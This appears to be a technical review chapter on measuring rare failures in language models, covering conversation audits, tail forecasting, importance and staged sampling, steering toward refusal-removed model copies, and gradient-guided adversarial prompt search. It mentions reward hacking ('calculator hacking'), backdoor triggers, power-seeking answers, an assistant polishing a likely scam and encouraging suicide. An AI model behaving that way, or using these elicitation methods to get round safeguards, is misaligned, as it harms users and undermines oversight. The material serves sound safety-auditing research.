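Williams and colleagues calculated how common an unlisted behaviour would have to be for their audit to find it. They assumed that the audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, and that there were at most ten unknown types of misbehaviour. Under these assumptions, the audit would have a 95 per cent chance of catching every type that occurs at least 2.86 times per 100,000 conversations, or 20 times on average in the sample. For a named behaviour with a perfect judge, the rule of three gives a limit of 0.43 per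 100,000 from the same sample. Not knowing what to look for therefore raises the lowest detectable rate almost sevenfold, even if we generously assume that the audit never overlooks a behaviour with ten examples.

There is little evidence for that assumption. The audit found no new type of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's traffic, but this could mean either that there was none or that the audit missed it. In a retrospective test, the audit did find calculator hacking in replays for GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared. But calculator hacking was that model's most frequent misaligned behaviour, so the test shows little about how well the audit finds rarer ones.

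Once a model is in use, people's reactions offer another way to find failures that nobody named in advance. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had language models read past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse, consider whether the assistant had caused it, and group the problems they found into common themes. In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, and the assistant supplied code that deleted entire rows. The request was ambiguous, and the mistake became clear only when the user complained about the lost data. In another, the assistant ended eight messages in a row by offering to take the obvious next step instead of taking it. Each message was harmless on its own and would probably have passed a test that graded single responses.

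Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for its models. They are a good place to start reading, but most violations will be in other conversations unless such conversations are very common. If they made up 5 per cent of all conversations, for instance, they would contain only about 10 per cent of the violations. A user who is happy with a harmful response may show no sign of trouble. Sheahan describes a probable romance scam in which the assistant polished a request for a gift card. The system flagged the conversation because it misclassified the pleas in the user's draft as the user's own distress, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch.

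The quality of the reviewing model matters too. On a test set labelled by human experts, GPT-5 found more of the problems with fewer false alarms than OpenAI's older o3 and o1 models. The set contained a higher share of problems than real traffic does, so the results do not show how many false alarms to expect in ordinary use. The method can also only be used after release, because a replayed conversation ends with the new model's response, before anyone has reacted to it.

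### Forecasting the worst prompt

A sample with no hits puts an upper limit on how common a behaviour is, but a developer may also want to know how likely the worst prompt is to produce it once the model is released and receives far more prompts. Jones and colleagues try to forecast this from tests that may contain no hits. Their method uses each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt produces the behaviour, which is informative even when it is tiny. Two prompts may both have produced only safe responses, yet one may have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response and the other a one-in-10,000 chance. The forecast extrapolates from how quickly the highest of these probabilities rise as the sample grows.

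The method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher score means a higher probability, and the double logarithm makes it possible to compare probabilities that differ by many orders of magnitude. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The method assumes that among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share follows a straight line:

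log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores. The upper tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of the three standard distributions for the largest value in a sample, has this shape. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to scores they have not observed.

To forecast the worst of n prompts, they look for the score Q(n) that one prompt in n exceeds. At that score the share is 1/n, so −log n = aQ(n) + b, which rearranges to:

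Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The original paper prints log n − b at this step, which is a sign error. Converting the score back gives the forecast probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The values of −log p are 13.8 and 9.2, a fall of one third. On a straight line, −log p falls by another third each time the prompts become ten times rarer:

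| Share of prompts | −log p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 |

The forecast is therefore that the worst of 100,000 prompts will produce a harmful response about once in 60 attempts, even though a test of 1,000 prompts might find none that fails more than once in 10,000 attempts. The formula gives the same answer with a = −5.68 and b = −19.5, whereas the misprinted version would give a probability of 0.996. Small errors in the data grow as the line extends. Halving the probability at one in 1,000 would lower the forecast from 0.017 to 0.006.

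Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and they calculated the probability that each prompt would produce one particular harmful sentence. When they used samples of 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, which suggests that some forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten. The average error rose to 2.4 orders of magnitude when they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the scores instead of a straight line to the top ten. The log-normal fit also underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the straight line.

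Calculating the probability that a model will produce one exact sentence takes little compute, but this probability understates the risk because the model can give the same information in many different words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues instead sampled at least 100 responses to each prompt and counted those that contained a key term. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 for assuming that the worst prompt after release would be no worse than the worst one in the test.

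This accuracy requires many samples. Sampling 100 responses to each of 900 prompts takes 90,000 responses, as many as a deployment that answers 90,000 prompts once each. Even 100 responses per prompt are too few to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in 10,000, since both will usually give zero hits. Jones and colleagues suggest abandoning low-risk prompts early to save samples, and Angell and colleagues make similar forecasts from a reweighted estimate of each prompt's risk that takes less computation.

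Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would answer multiple-choice questions with a misaligned option, such as one that increased its own power. They varied the system prompt, the developer's instructions that set the model's role. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer under any system prompt had an average error of 0.05, against 0.12 for the log-normal method. Forecasts matter most when no system prompt in the test set has made the misaligned answer more likely than not. In those cases, the error of their forecasts was 0.14, against 0.18, a much smaller advantage over the log-normal method.

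### When the tail does not follow the line

Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment prompts from the same source and never forecast for more than a few hundred thousand prompts. Forecasting for billions of prompts assumes the straight-line pattern holds far beyond any data they checked.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that forecasting from a small sample can fail much sooner on real users' prompts. They took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and calculated the probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. They then used a sample of the prompts to forecast the highest probability in a larger set. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability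 among 2,050, and the result was about 60 times too low.

They identify two reasons the line may predict badly. The tail may curve, so that the scores of the riskiest prompts rise faster or more slowly than the line. Or the larger set may contain a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks, in which case the line describes only the ordinary prompts. For example, if one prompt in 10,000 is of an unusually risky kind, a test of 1,000 will probably contain none, while a deployment of a million will contain about a hundred.

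This may explain why the two studies disagree about the direction of the error. Jones and colleagues' method usually overestimated the risk, and Schwarzer and Niekum show that the way it ranks the top ten scores tends to produce overestimates when the tail is straight. But for each substance, the prompts in the original study all came from one model following one set of instructions, so they were probably much more alike than real users' prompts. A more varied source can include more rare, risky kinds of prompt, which makes underestimates more likely. Auditors therefore have most reason to be cautious about a forecast of low risk when the inputs are diverse, as they are in most deployments.

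To fix this, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model so that its worst failures do follow the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts, where the training was gentler. It may help a developer who is still willing to change the model, but not an auditor who has to assess it as it stands.

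### Failures outside the sample

Drawing more samples cannot make up for a source that lacks the relevant inputs. Kaur describes the extreme case, where a model fails only on a kind of input that users send all the time but the test source almost never produces. The model could pass every test and still fail constantly in use. The 3/n bound therefore applies only to the distribution the auditor sampled, unless there is some reason to think the failure rate carries over to other distributions.

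Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Finding nothing with these prompts is therefore little evidence about what ordinary users would encounter. The prompts may still be suitable for testing deliberate misuse, since the real queries came from ordinary use and attackers' prompts might look more like the test sets.

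Replayed conversations come much closer to real use, but they are always conversations with an older model. If a new model can control a user's computer and its predecessor could not, few of the old conversations will include requests to do so. Williams and colleagues tested successive models in one series, and they acknowledge that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

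A backdoor with an arbitrary trigger is even harder to find. Ordinary users have no reason to type Khilar's four-token phrase, so a million replayed conversations would almost certainly not contain it. The estimated rate of the behaviour would then be zero, which is very nearly correct for ordinary users but offers no protection against the person who planted the trigger.

Some failures lie within the sampled distribution but are too rare to find with the available number of samples. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million replays, and a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once would take 30 million. Measuring its rate to within about 10 per cent would take around 100 occurrences, or a billion replays. Eshra and colleagues cite this loss of resolution as the reason for their staged method. Williams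 and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

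## Reweighted and staged sampling for very rare events

The correction that Williams and colleagues suggest for oversampled conversations is a form of importance sampling. The auditor draws prompts from a proposal distribution, a new source in which hits are more common, and gives each hit a weight that undoes the oversampling. If p(x) is the probability of prompt x in the original input distribution, q(x) its probability in the proposal, and h(x) is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, then:

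P(hit) = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

The two sums are equal because q(x) cancels. The second sum is an average over prompts drawn from the proposal, so the auditor can estimate it by drawing n prompts, adding up the weights p(x)/q(x) of the hits and dividing by n. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every prompt that leads to a hit.

### Good and bad proposals

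Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is about a certain drug, and a model gives dangerous advice in response to 1 per cent of those prompts and no others. The overall rate is one in a million. The auditor builds a proposal that draws half its prompts from ordinary traffic and half from only the drug prompts in that traffic. Prompts about the drug are now 5,000 times as common, so each has a weight of 0.0002. A sample of 1,000 should contain about 500 of them and five hits, which gives an estimate of 5 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in a million. Direct sampling would need about five million draws to get five hits.

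If the auditor picks the wrong drug, the sample will almost certainly contain no hits, and the estimate will be zero.

A proposal that covers only some of the failures is more misleading. Suppose the model also gives dangerous advice on every prompt about a second drug, and these make up nine prompts in a million. The true failure rate is now ten in a million. The proposal draws these prompts only through its ordinary half, so each has a weight of 2. More than 99 per cent of samples of 1,000 will contain none of them and give an estimate of around one in a million, ten times too low. Nearly all the rest will contain exactly one, which raises the estimate to about 2,000 in a million, 200 times too high. The estimates still average ten in a million, but no single estimate is close, and an auditor who sees five hits with small, equal weights would have no sign that anything is wrong. Without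 the ordinary half, the proposal would never draw prompts about the second drug, and the estimate would settle at one in a million however large the sample.

The ideal proposal is the behaviour posterior, the original distribution restricted to hits. Every draw from it is a hit with weight P(hit), so a single draw would give P(hit) exactly. But computing that weight requires already knowing P(hit), so practical methods can only approximate this proposal.

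Researchers studied rare failures in other kinds of AI before language models. Uesato and colleagues (2018) looked for rare crashes in simulated driving agents and used the failures of weaker agents to choose which situations to test. Webb and colleagues (2019) applied staged sampling to image classifiers, whose inputs can vary by tiny amounts.

### A benchmark with known probabilities

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ran the first systematic test on language models. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice after a random prompt. The prompts were 21 to 34 tokens long and came from eight sources, including hexadecimal digits, fragments of Python code, and random English or Spanish words. Every source chose the token at each position independently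 of the other tokens in the prompt.

To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion (2³²) prompts from each source. They then selected up to 256 target tokens per source with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each estimation method about 65,536 (2¹⁶) model calls. In that many random draws, a token with probability 10⁻⁵ has a roughly even chance of appearing at least once, and a token with probability 10⁻⁹ has a chance of about one in 15,000.

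Two of their methods are importance samplers that use gradients to build the proposal. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) starts from the original source and goes through 256 rounds. In each round it draws 256 prompts from the current proposal and computes the gradient of the target token's logit, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary at every position. ITGIS averages the scores over the batch and combines them with those from earlier rounds, giving each round 0.9 times the influence of the one after it. It then updates the proposal at each position i:

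qᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ(x) × exp(sᵢ(x)/T)

Here sᵢ(x) is the combined score of token x, and T controls how far the proposal moves from the original source. At T = 1, if one token scores 3 points higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's increases by a factor of about 20. Each round also produces an importance-sampling estimate, and the final answer is the average of all 256 estimates.

ITGIS still chooses each token independently, so it cannot favour particular combinations. If the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens match, ITGIS can make some tokens more common in both positions, but it cannot make the token in one position depend on the token in the other.

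Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) removes this restriction by scoring the whole prompt with the target's actual logit, M(x):

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(M(x)/T)

Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, because turning the right-hand side into probabilities would require adding it up over every possible prompt. MHIS instead takes a random walk from prompt to prompt. At each step it picks a position at random, computes the gradient there, and draws a replacement token that the gradient favours, a move adapted from the token-replacement searches in the next section. It then calculates the ratio

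r = [q(x′) φ(x|x′)] / [q(x) φ(x′|x)]

where x is the current prompt, x′ the altered one, and φ(x′|x) the probability of suggesting x′ from x. The walk moves to x′ with probability r, or with certainty if r is above 1. The φ terms correct for changes that are easier to suggest than to reverse. After enough steps, the walk visits each prompt about as often as q requires. Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks in parallel, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each and used the next 2,048. The discarded steps put MHIS at one and a half times the nominal budget.

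Unlike both samplers, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) does not have to find prompts that produce the target token. It runs the model on 65,536 random prompts and records the final activations, the 512 numbers from which the model computes its logits. It rescales the activations so that these numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then finds the shortest vector in the rescaled space that would make the target the top token, and splits each recorded activation into a part along that vector's direction, a, and a remainder, b.

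If a and b are independent, any a could have occurred with any b. QLD therefore combines every a with every b, which turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. It then calculates the share that would produce the target. For a given b, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval, so QLD can sort the a values and count how many fall inside it instead of checking every combination.

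The gain depends on how evenly the two parts contribute. If they contribute equally, an event of probability p needs about 1/√p samples instead of 1/p, or 10,000 instead of 100 million for a one-in-100-million event. If *a* alone determines the output, there is no gain. The independence assumption can fail because uncorrelated quantities may still depend on each other. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved but levelled off at a worse result than the importance samplers achieved, which suggests the assumption is the main problem. A simpler baseline, Gaussian Logit Difference, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

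Wu and Hilton scored an estimate p̂ of a true probability p by the loss p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate. These are the averages over the eight sources:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

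The constant guess replaces direct sampling, which would usually return zero. On average, ITGIS did best on the one-layer model, the two samplers did about equally well at two layers, and MHIS did clearly better at four. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models responding more to combinations of tokens, which ITGIS cannot represent. Results differed greatly between sources, and on Spanish text MHIS did worse than QLD at every model size.

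Even the best of these results, a loss of 1.48, is rough. An estimate would have that loss if it were nearly four times too low or about eleven times too high. This is still useful when the possible answers span four orders of magnitude, but it is much less precise than a direct count of a common behaviour.

The setting is also far from a real audit. The prompts are mostly gibberish, and the "behaviour" is a single token at temperature 0. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about one particular token could filter it out. Later work covers whole responses and larger models, including some that researchers could access only as black boxes.

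### Reaching a rare event in stages

Staged sampling replaces one very rare event with a chain of more common ones. If F₁ to F₆ are increasingly severe outcomes and each includes all the later ones, then:

P(F₆) = P(F₁) × P(F₂|F₁) × … × P(F₆|F₅)

Six stages with a probability of 0.1 each give an overall probability of 10⁻⁶, and an auditor can measure a probability of 0.1 with a few hundred samples. However, each later stage needs new samples that already pass the previous stage's threshold, and these are difficult to get.

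Eshra and colleagues do this in a system called RareTrap, which builds each prompt from 200 random numbers. RareTrap sends 1,000 random prompts to the model, scores the responses, and sets the first threshold at the score reached by the top 100. Each of those 100 prompts then starts a random walk of nine steps. Each step slightly changes the prompt's numbers, builds a new prompt from them and sends it to the model. If the new response scores below the threshold, the walk stays at the previous prompt. The 100 starting points and 900 steps form a new set of 1,000, and its top 100 set the next threshold.

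At this rate, estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million event would take 5,500 model calls (1,000 + 5 × 900). If the samples within each stage were independent, the estimate would have a standard error of about 23 per cent, and direct sampling would need around 19 million calls to match it. The real error would be larger, because each step of a walk resembles the one before. Eshra and colleagues have not tested RareTrap on events this rare. Their lowest estimates are around 2 in 10,000, and they make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities.

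In one run, they estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high reasoning setting, produced at least 20,000 tokens. They used successive thresholds of 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, each passed by a tenth of the responses at that stage. About a third of the final set reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1³ × 0.335, or 3.35 in 10,000. The run took 3,700 calls, in which direct sampling would have found about one case. The provider's safety filter blocked 73 per cent of the initial random prompts but only about 30 per cent of prompts by the fourth stage, because blocked prompts could not produce long responses and dropped out.

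To check the estimates, Eshra and colleagues ran RareTrap five times in each of four settings where direct sampling was feasible. In all four, the average estimate fell within the direct sample's 95 per cent interval. But runs can stall when many responses have the same score. In one test on Qwen3-14B with 100 underlying numbers instead of 200, the threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two consecutive stages, and the paper gives no probability for that run. Ties can also bias an estimate, because more than a tenth of the samples may pass a threshold that RareTrap counts as one in ten.

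Staged sampling also requires a partial-credit signal, and a poor signal can steer the search in the wrong direction. If the prompts closest to a rare failure produce ordinary responses until one last change is made to them, the early stages will discard those prompts.

### Staged sampling on activations

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) apply staged sampling to activations instead of prompts. Activations can change by small amounts, and they give a natural graded score, the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. The target becomes the top choice when this score rises above zero.

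Their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), first fits a probability distribution to the activations that random prompts produce. It then keeps a population of activations and raises the threshold in stages. At each stage it discards the activations below the threshold, copies the rest, and moves the copies so they are no longer identical. Each move combines random noise with a step along the gradient of the fitted distribution, and GA-AMLS rejects any move that takes a copy below the threshold. The gradient keeps the activations close to ones that real prompts might produce, and only the rising threshold pushes them towards the target token.

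Parulekar and Liu tested GA-AMLS on Wu and Hilton's benchmark and found that the ranking of methods depends on the loss function. Wu and Hilton's loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance samplers often give for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor would not have.

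Parulekar and Liu instead propose a loss that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable balance:

B = ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = p̂

Setting α = 2 and ε = 0 gives Wu and Hilton's loss. At α = 1.5, the loss penalises an underestimate by some factor about as much as an overestimate by the same factor. With this setting, GA-AMLS beat every other method on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD beat GA-AMLS on the lopsided losses, which penalise overestimates lightly. Its advantage there comes from its tendency to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, rather than from greater accuracy. An auditor screening for catastrophes might still reasonably prefer a method that errs on the high side.

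The benchmark is uncertain for very rare tokens. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 2³² draws, so the benchmark's estimate of its probability has a standard error of 48 per cent. This error is still small compared with the methods' errors.

GA-AMLS estimates a probability without producing a prompt, and some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any prompt, so it can't give an auditor an example of the failure. Its estimate also depends on the fitted distribution, and Parulekar and Liu trace some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tails. They have tested it only on the same three small models.

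### Splitting partial responses

The methods so far estimate how often random prompts cause a behaviour. Other researchers fix the prompt and estimate the probability that it causes the behaviour. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) does this by shifting sampling effort towards promising responses while the model is still writing them.

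The method starts many responses to the same prompt, each with an equal weight, and pauses them at regular checkpoints. At each checkpoint it sorts the partial responses into groups, then copies some and drops others so that every group has about the same number. The total weight of each group stays the same. Suppose that 95 of 100 partial stories are innocent and five are turning nasty. After resampling there are 50 of each, with a weight of 0.019 for each innocent story and 0.001 for each nasty one. At the end, the estimated probability of the behaviour is the total weight of the responses that show it.

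Unlike GA-AMLS, the weighted ensemble produces actual responses, and its estimate is right on average however the method forms the groups. But a poor grouping makes individual estimates much less reliable. Liu and colleagues tested this on a 33-million-parameter story-writing model with a prompt that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 responses. They gave each run 14,336 samples and calculated how many direct samples one weighted-ensemble sample was worth:

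| How the method groups partial responses | Direct samples per weighted-ensemble sample | Runs with an estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.18 | 91.2% |
| By toxicity score so far | 0.38 | 5.9% |
| By the model's activations, then by toxicity score | 2.16 | 2.9% |

The toxicity score did badly on its own because the first few words of a story rarely show where it is heading. Activations contain earlier clues, but even the best grouping only about doubled the efficiency of direct sampling. Estimates from individual runs still had a standard deviation larger than the probability being estimated.

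The method was much better at finding examples. Direct sampling with the same budget would find no toxic story in about 84 per cent of runs, compared with 2.9 per cent for the method's best grouping. The method would help an auditor who wants a transcript to study far more than one who wants a precise rate.

### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Importance sampling also works for responses to a single prompt. Angell and colleagues use an altered copy of the target model as the proposal. They average the activations at one layer separately for safe and unsafe examples, and take the difference between the two averages as a steering vector, which they add to the activations as the model writes. They then weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

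These weights can become extreme because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If steering makes each of 200 tokens just 10 per cent more likely, the response gets a weight of about one in 190 million. To limit this, Angell and colleagues blend the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, and they can switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. If the switch comes after ten tokens, the other 190 have the same probability under both models and cancel out, so the weight is 0.39.

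They choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point by testing many combinations on a tenth of the queries, then use one setting for all queries. They report that this matches direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. They checked their estimates for harmful requests against 10,000 direct samples per query. At that probability, 10,000 samples contain only one hit on average, so the evidence for the rarest cases is weak.

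Liu and colleagues compared this method with their own on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples per run and averaging five runs:

| Type of request | Rate in 10,000 direct samples | Error with steered proposals | Error with weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 31% | 14% |
| Hate or harassment | 3.8% | 44% | 16% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 26% |

The weighted ensemble did better on all three behaviours, but they are common enough to estimate by direct sampling. Five direct runs of the same size would have standard errors of about 9, 7 and 28 per cent, so the comparison does not show that either method is worth the extra effort at these rates.

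The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when an auditor changes the definition of the behaviour after sampling. A proposal built for one definition may hardly ever produce responses that count only under a broader definition. In a test on the story-writing model, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling and reused the same responses. At the lowest threshold, the estimates from steered proposals were off by 58 per cent, while those from the weighted ensembles that used activations were within about 2 per cent.

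Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use a less safe version of the model but do not reweight its responses. They blend the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy altered to remove its tendency to refuse. A setting α runs from 0 for the altered copy to 1 for the original. They measure how often the blended model complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is fairly common, then extend the trend to α = 1. The logarithm of the compliance rate follows a roughly straight line once the rate is below 50 per cent. For example, if the rate fell from 10 per cent at α = 0.6 to 1 per cent at α = 0.7, the predicted rate for the original model would be one in 100,000.

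Pernice and Aranguri took requests that the original model had refused 100 times in a row and tried to predict which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method did as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses. It also beat importance sampling, but the version they tested took whole responses from the altered copy, without the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights. The test measures how well the method ranks requests, not how accurate its probabilities are. The straight line is also only an observed pattern, which they warn may not hold elsewhere.

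### How typical the hits are

A steered or specially prompted model may produce many hits that the original model would almost never write. Xun and colleagues built PosteriorBench to measure this. They took 20 short prompts from WildChat and, for each, collected 50 million responses of up to 50 tokens from the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B. They then searched these billion responses for seven easily recognised behaviours, such as swearing, mentioning goblins or using a Chinese character. For each behaviour they picked three prompts, one where it was rarest, one where it was most common and one in between, which gave 21 tasks with probabilities from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹.

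A method has to build a sampler that produces the behaviour at least 10 per cent of the time and costs no more than two ordinary model runs per response. PosteriorBench records how many model runs it took to build the sampler and how closely its hits match the real ones. If p_S(y) is the probability of response y among the original model's hits and q_S(y) its probability among the sampler's hits, the two measures of fidelity are:

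Forward KL = average of log[p_S(y)/q_S(y)] over the original model's hits

Reverse KL = average of log[q_S(y)/p_S(y)] over the sampler's hits

Forward and reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence are both zero for a perfect match. Forward KL is high when the sampler misses some of the ways the model shows the behaviour, and reverse KL is high when the sampler's hits are unrealistic. Xun and colleagues cap each response's contribution to forward KL at 50 so that one missed response cannot make it infinite.

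In one task, the model was asked what "get sandbagged" means and swore in about one response in 18,000. Three samplers for this task gave these results:

| Sampler | Model runs to build it | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned on real hits | 3,700,000 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Best of several system prompts | 19,000 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Steering vector | 33,000 | 50.0 | 47.3 |

The steered model swore in the middle of gibberish. The prompted model wrote readable text, but its typical hit was tens of billions of times more likely under that model than among the original model's hits. The fine-tuned model came much closer to matching the original model's hits, but an auditor would already get about 200 genuine hits by running the original model 3.7 million times.

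A sampler with poor fidelity is also a poor proposal for importance sampling. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018) showed that the number of samples required grows roughly as the exponential of the forward KL. A KL of 3.1 requires about 20 samples, but a KL of 25 requires around 70 billion, far more than direct sampling would need. In line with this, Xun and colleagues found that samplers with lower KL gave more accurate probability estimates.

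Across the 21 tasks, no method was faithful while using little compute. Prompting and steering improved little beyond about 100,000 model runs. Fine-tuning on real hits needed about a million runs to match them, and none of the more elaborate training methods from earlier research clearly beat fine-tuning. Those methods try to save compute by learning from the sampler's own hits, but on the rarest tasks they often found too few hits to learn from.

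Some changes that took little extra compute did help. Drawing from a mixture of several good system prompts covered more of the real hits than using the best one alone. Xun and colleagues also tried the method of Angell and colleagues, which blends a sampler with the original model for the first part of a response and then switches to the original. This improved both measures for every sampling method they tried it on. The steering vector in the table was tested without this blending, so its result does not contradict the savings Angell and colleagues report.

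The methods did even worse on two more realistic behaviours from WeirdChat, encouraging suicide and claiming to have a physical body, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens. This is partly because KL adds up over a longer response. Encouraging suicide was also hard to elicit. The model did it unprompted about twice in 10,000 responses, but explicitly instructing it to do so never raised the rate to the required 10 per cent.

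## Gradient-guided search over text

Importance sampling works poorly when a behaviour is so rare that the sampler finds almost no hits to learn from. A gradient-guided search can start without any hits, but it needs white-box access and a differentiable score, such as the log-probability that the model will write a particular sentence. Wu and Hilton's importance samplers use gradients of this kind to estimate a probability, whereas a search only tries to maximise the score.

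### Why images are easier than text

A digital image is a grid of numbers, and each number can change by a small amount. The gradient shows how to change every pixel to raise the score, so a search can adjust the whole image at once, recompute the gradient and repeat. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used this method on language models that also accept images. They started from random noise and took up to 500 steps to make the response begin with a chosen offensive phrase. The search succeeded every time on all four models. Some of those models pass the image to Vicuna, a chat model on which the text searches of the time succeeded in at most 8 per cent of attempts.

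Text does not allow such small changes. A search could instead adjust each token's embedding freely, as if its numbers were pixels, but it would usually end at a point between tokens, which no text can produce. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, note that rounding to the nearest real token can undo most of the gain. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes a way round this when the text's activations have been recorded. The method optimises an unconstrained vector for one position, then runs the model on the nearest real tokens in turn until one reproduces the activations recorded there. An auditor looking for an unknown prompt has no recorded activations to match.

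### Estimating the effect of one replacement

Most methods therefore keep the prompt as real tokens throughout and use the gradient only to suggest replacements. Let s(e) be the score when the token at one position has embedding e and the rest of the prompt stays fixed. If g is the gradient of s at the current embedding, then for a nearby embedding:

s(e_new) ≈ s(e_old) + (e_new − e_old) · g

The last term estimates the gain from the replacement. It is the difference between the two embeddings multiplied by the gradient, entry by entry, and added up. *HotFlip* (2017), a method for fooling classifiers that read text one character at a time, introduced this kind of swap using derivatives with respect to the rows of zeros and ones described in the first section. This gives the same estimate because the model gets a token's embedding by multiplying its row by the table of all embeddings. The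 derivative for token v is therefore e_v · g, and subtracting the current token's derivative gives the estimated gain.

For example, suppose embeddings have only two entries, the current token is at (1, 0) and the gradient is (0.5, 2). A replacement at (0, 1) changes the embedding by (−1, 1), so its estimated gain is −1 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 1.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 for a token at (2, 0) and −0.6 for one at (−1, 0.2).

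These estimates assume that the gradient stays the same all the way to the new token. Suppose the true score is s(x, y) = 0.5x + 2y − 3y². Its gradient at (1, 0) is indeed (0.5, 2), but raising y helps only up to one third and then starts to hurt:

| Replacement | Estimated gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| (2, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (−1, 0.2) | −0.6 | −0.72 |

The token with the best estimate is the worst choice and would damage the prompt, but running the model on the top two candidates would find the improvement. Running the model on every possible replacement takes too much compute, so searches usually use the estimates to shortlist between ten and a few hundred candidates, run the model on each and keep the best.

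### AutoPrompt and ARCA

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used this procedure to find out what language models had learned. They worked with models that fill in a blank, and added the same few tokens to every film review so that the word in the blank would show whether the review was positive. At each step they used one batch of reviews to shortlist replacements for one token, tested the shortlist on a separate batch and kept the best. The best tokens they found for the model RoBERTa were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", placed after the review. With them, RoBERTa classified 91.4 per cent of reviews correctly, compared with 85.2 per cent with a sensible hand-written prompt. Hand-written prompts can therefore understate what a model can do, and the prompt that brings out an ability may make no sense to a reader.

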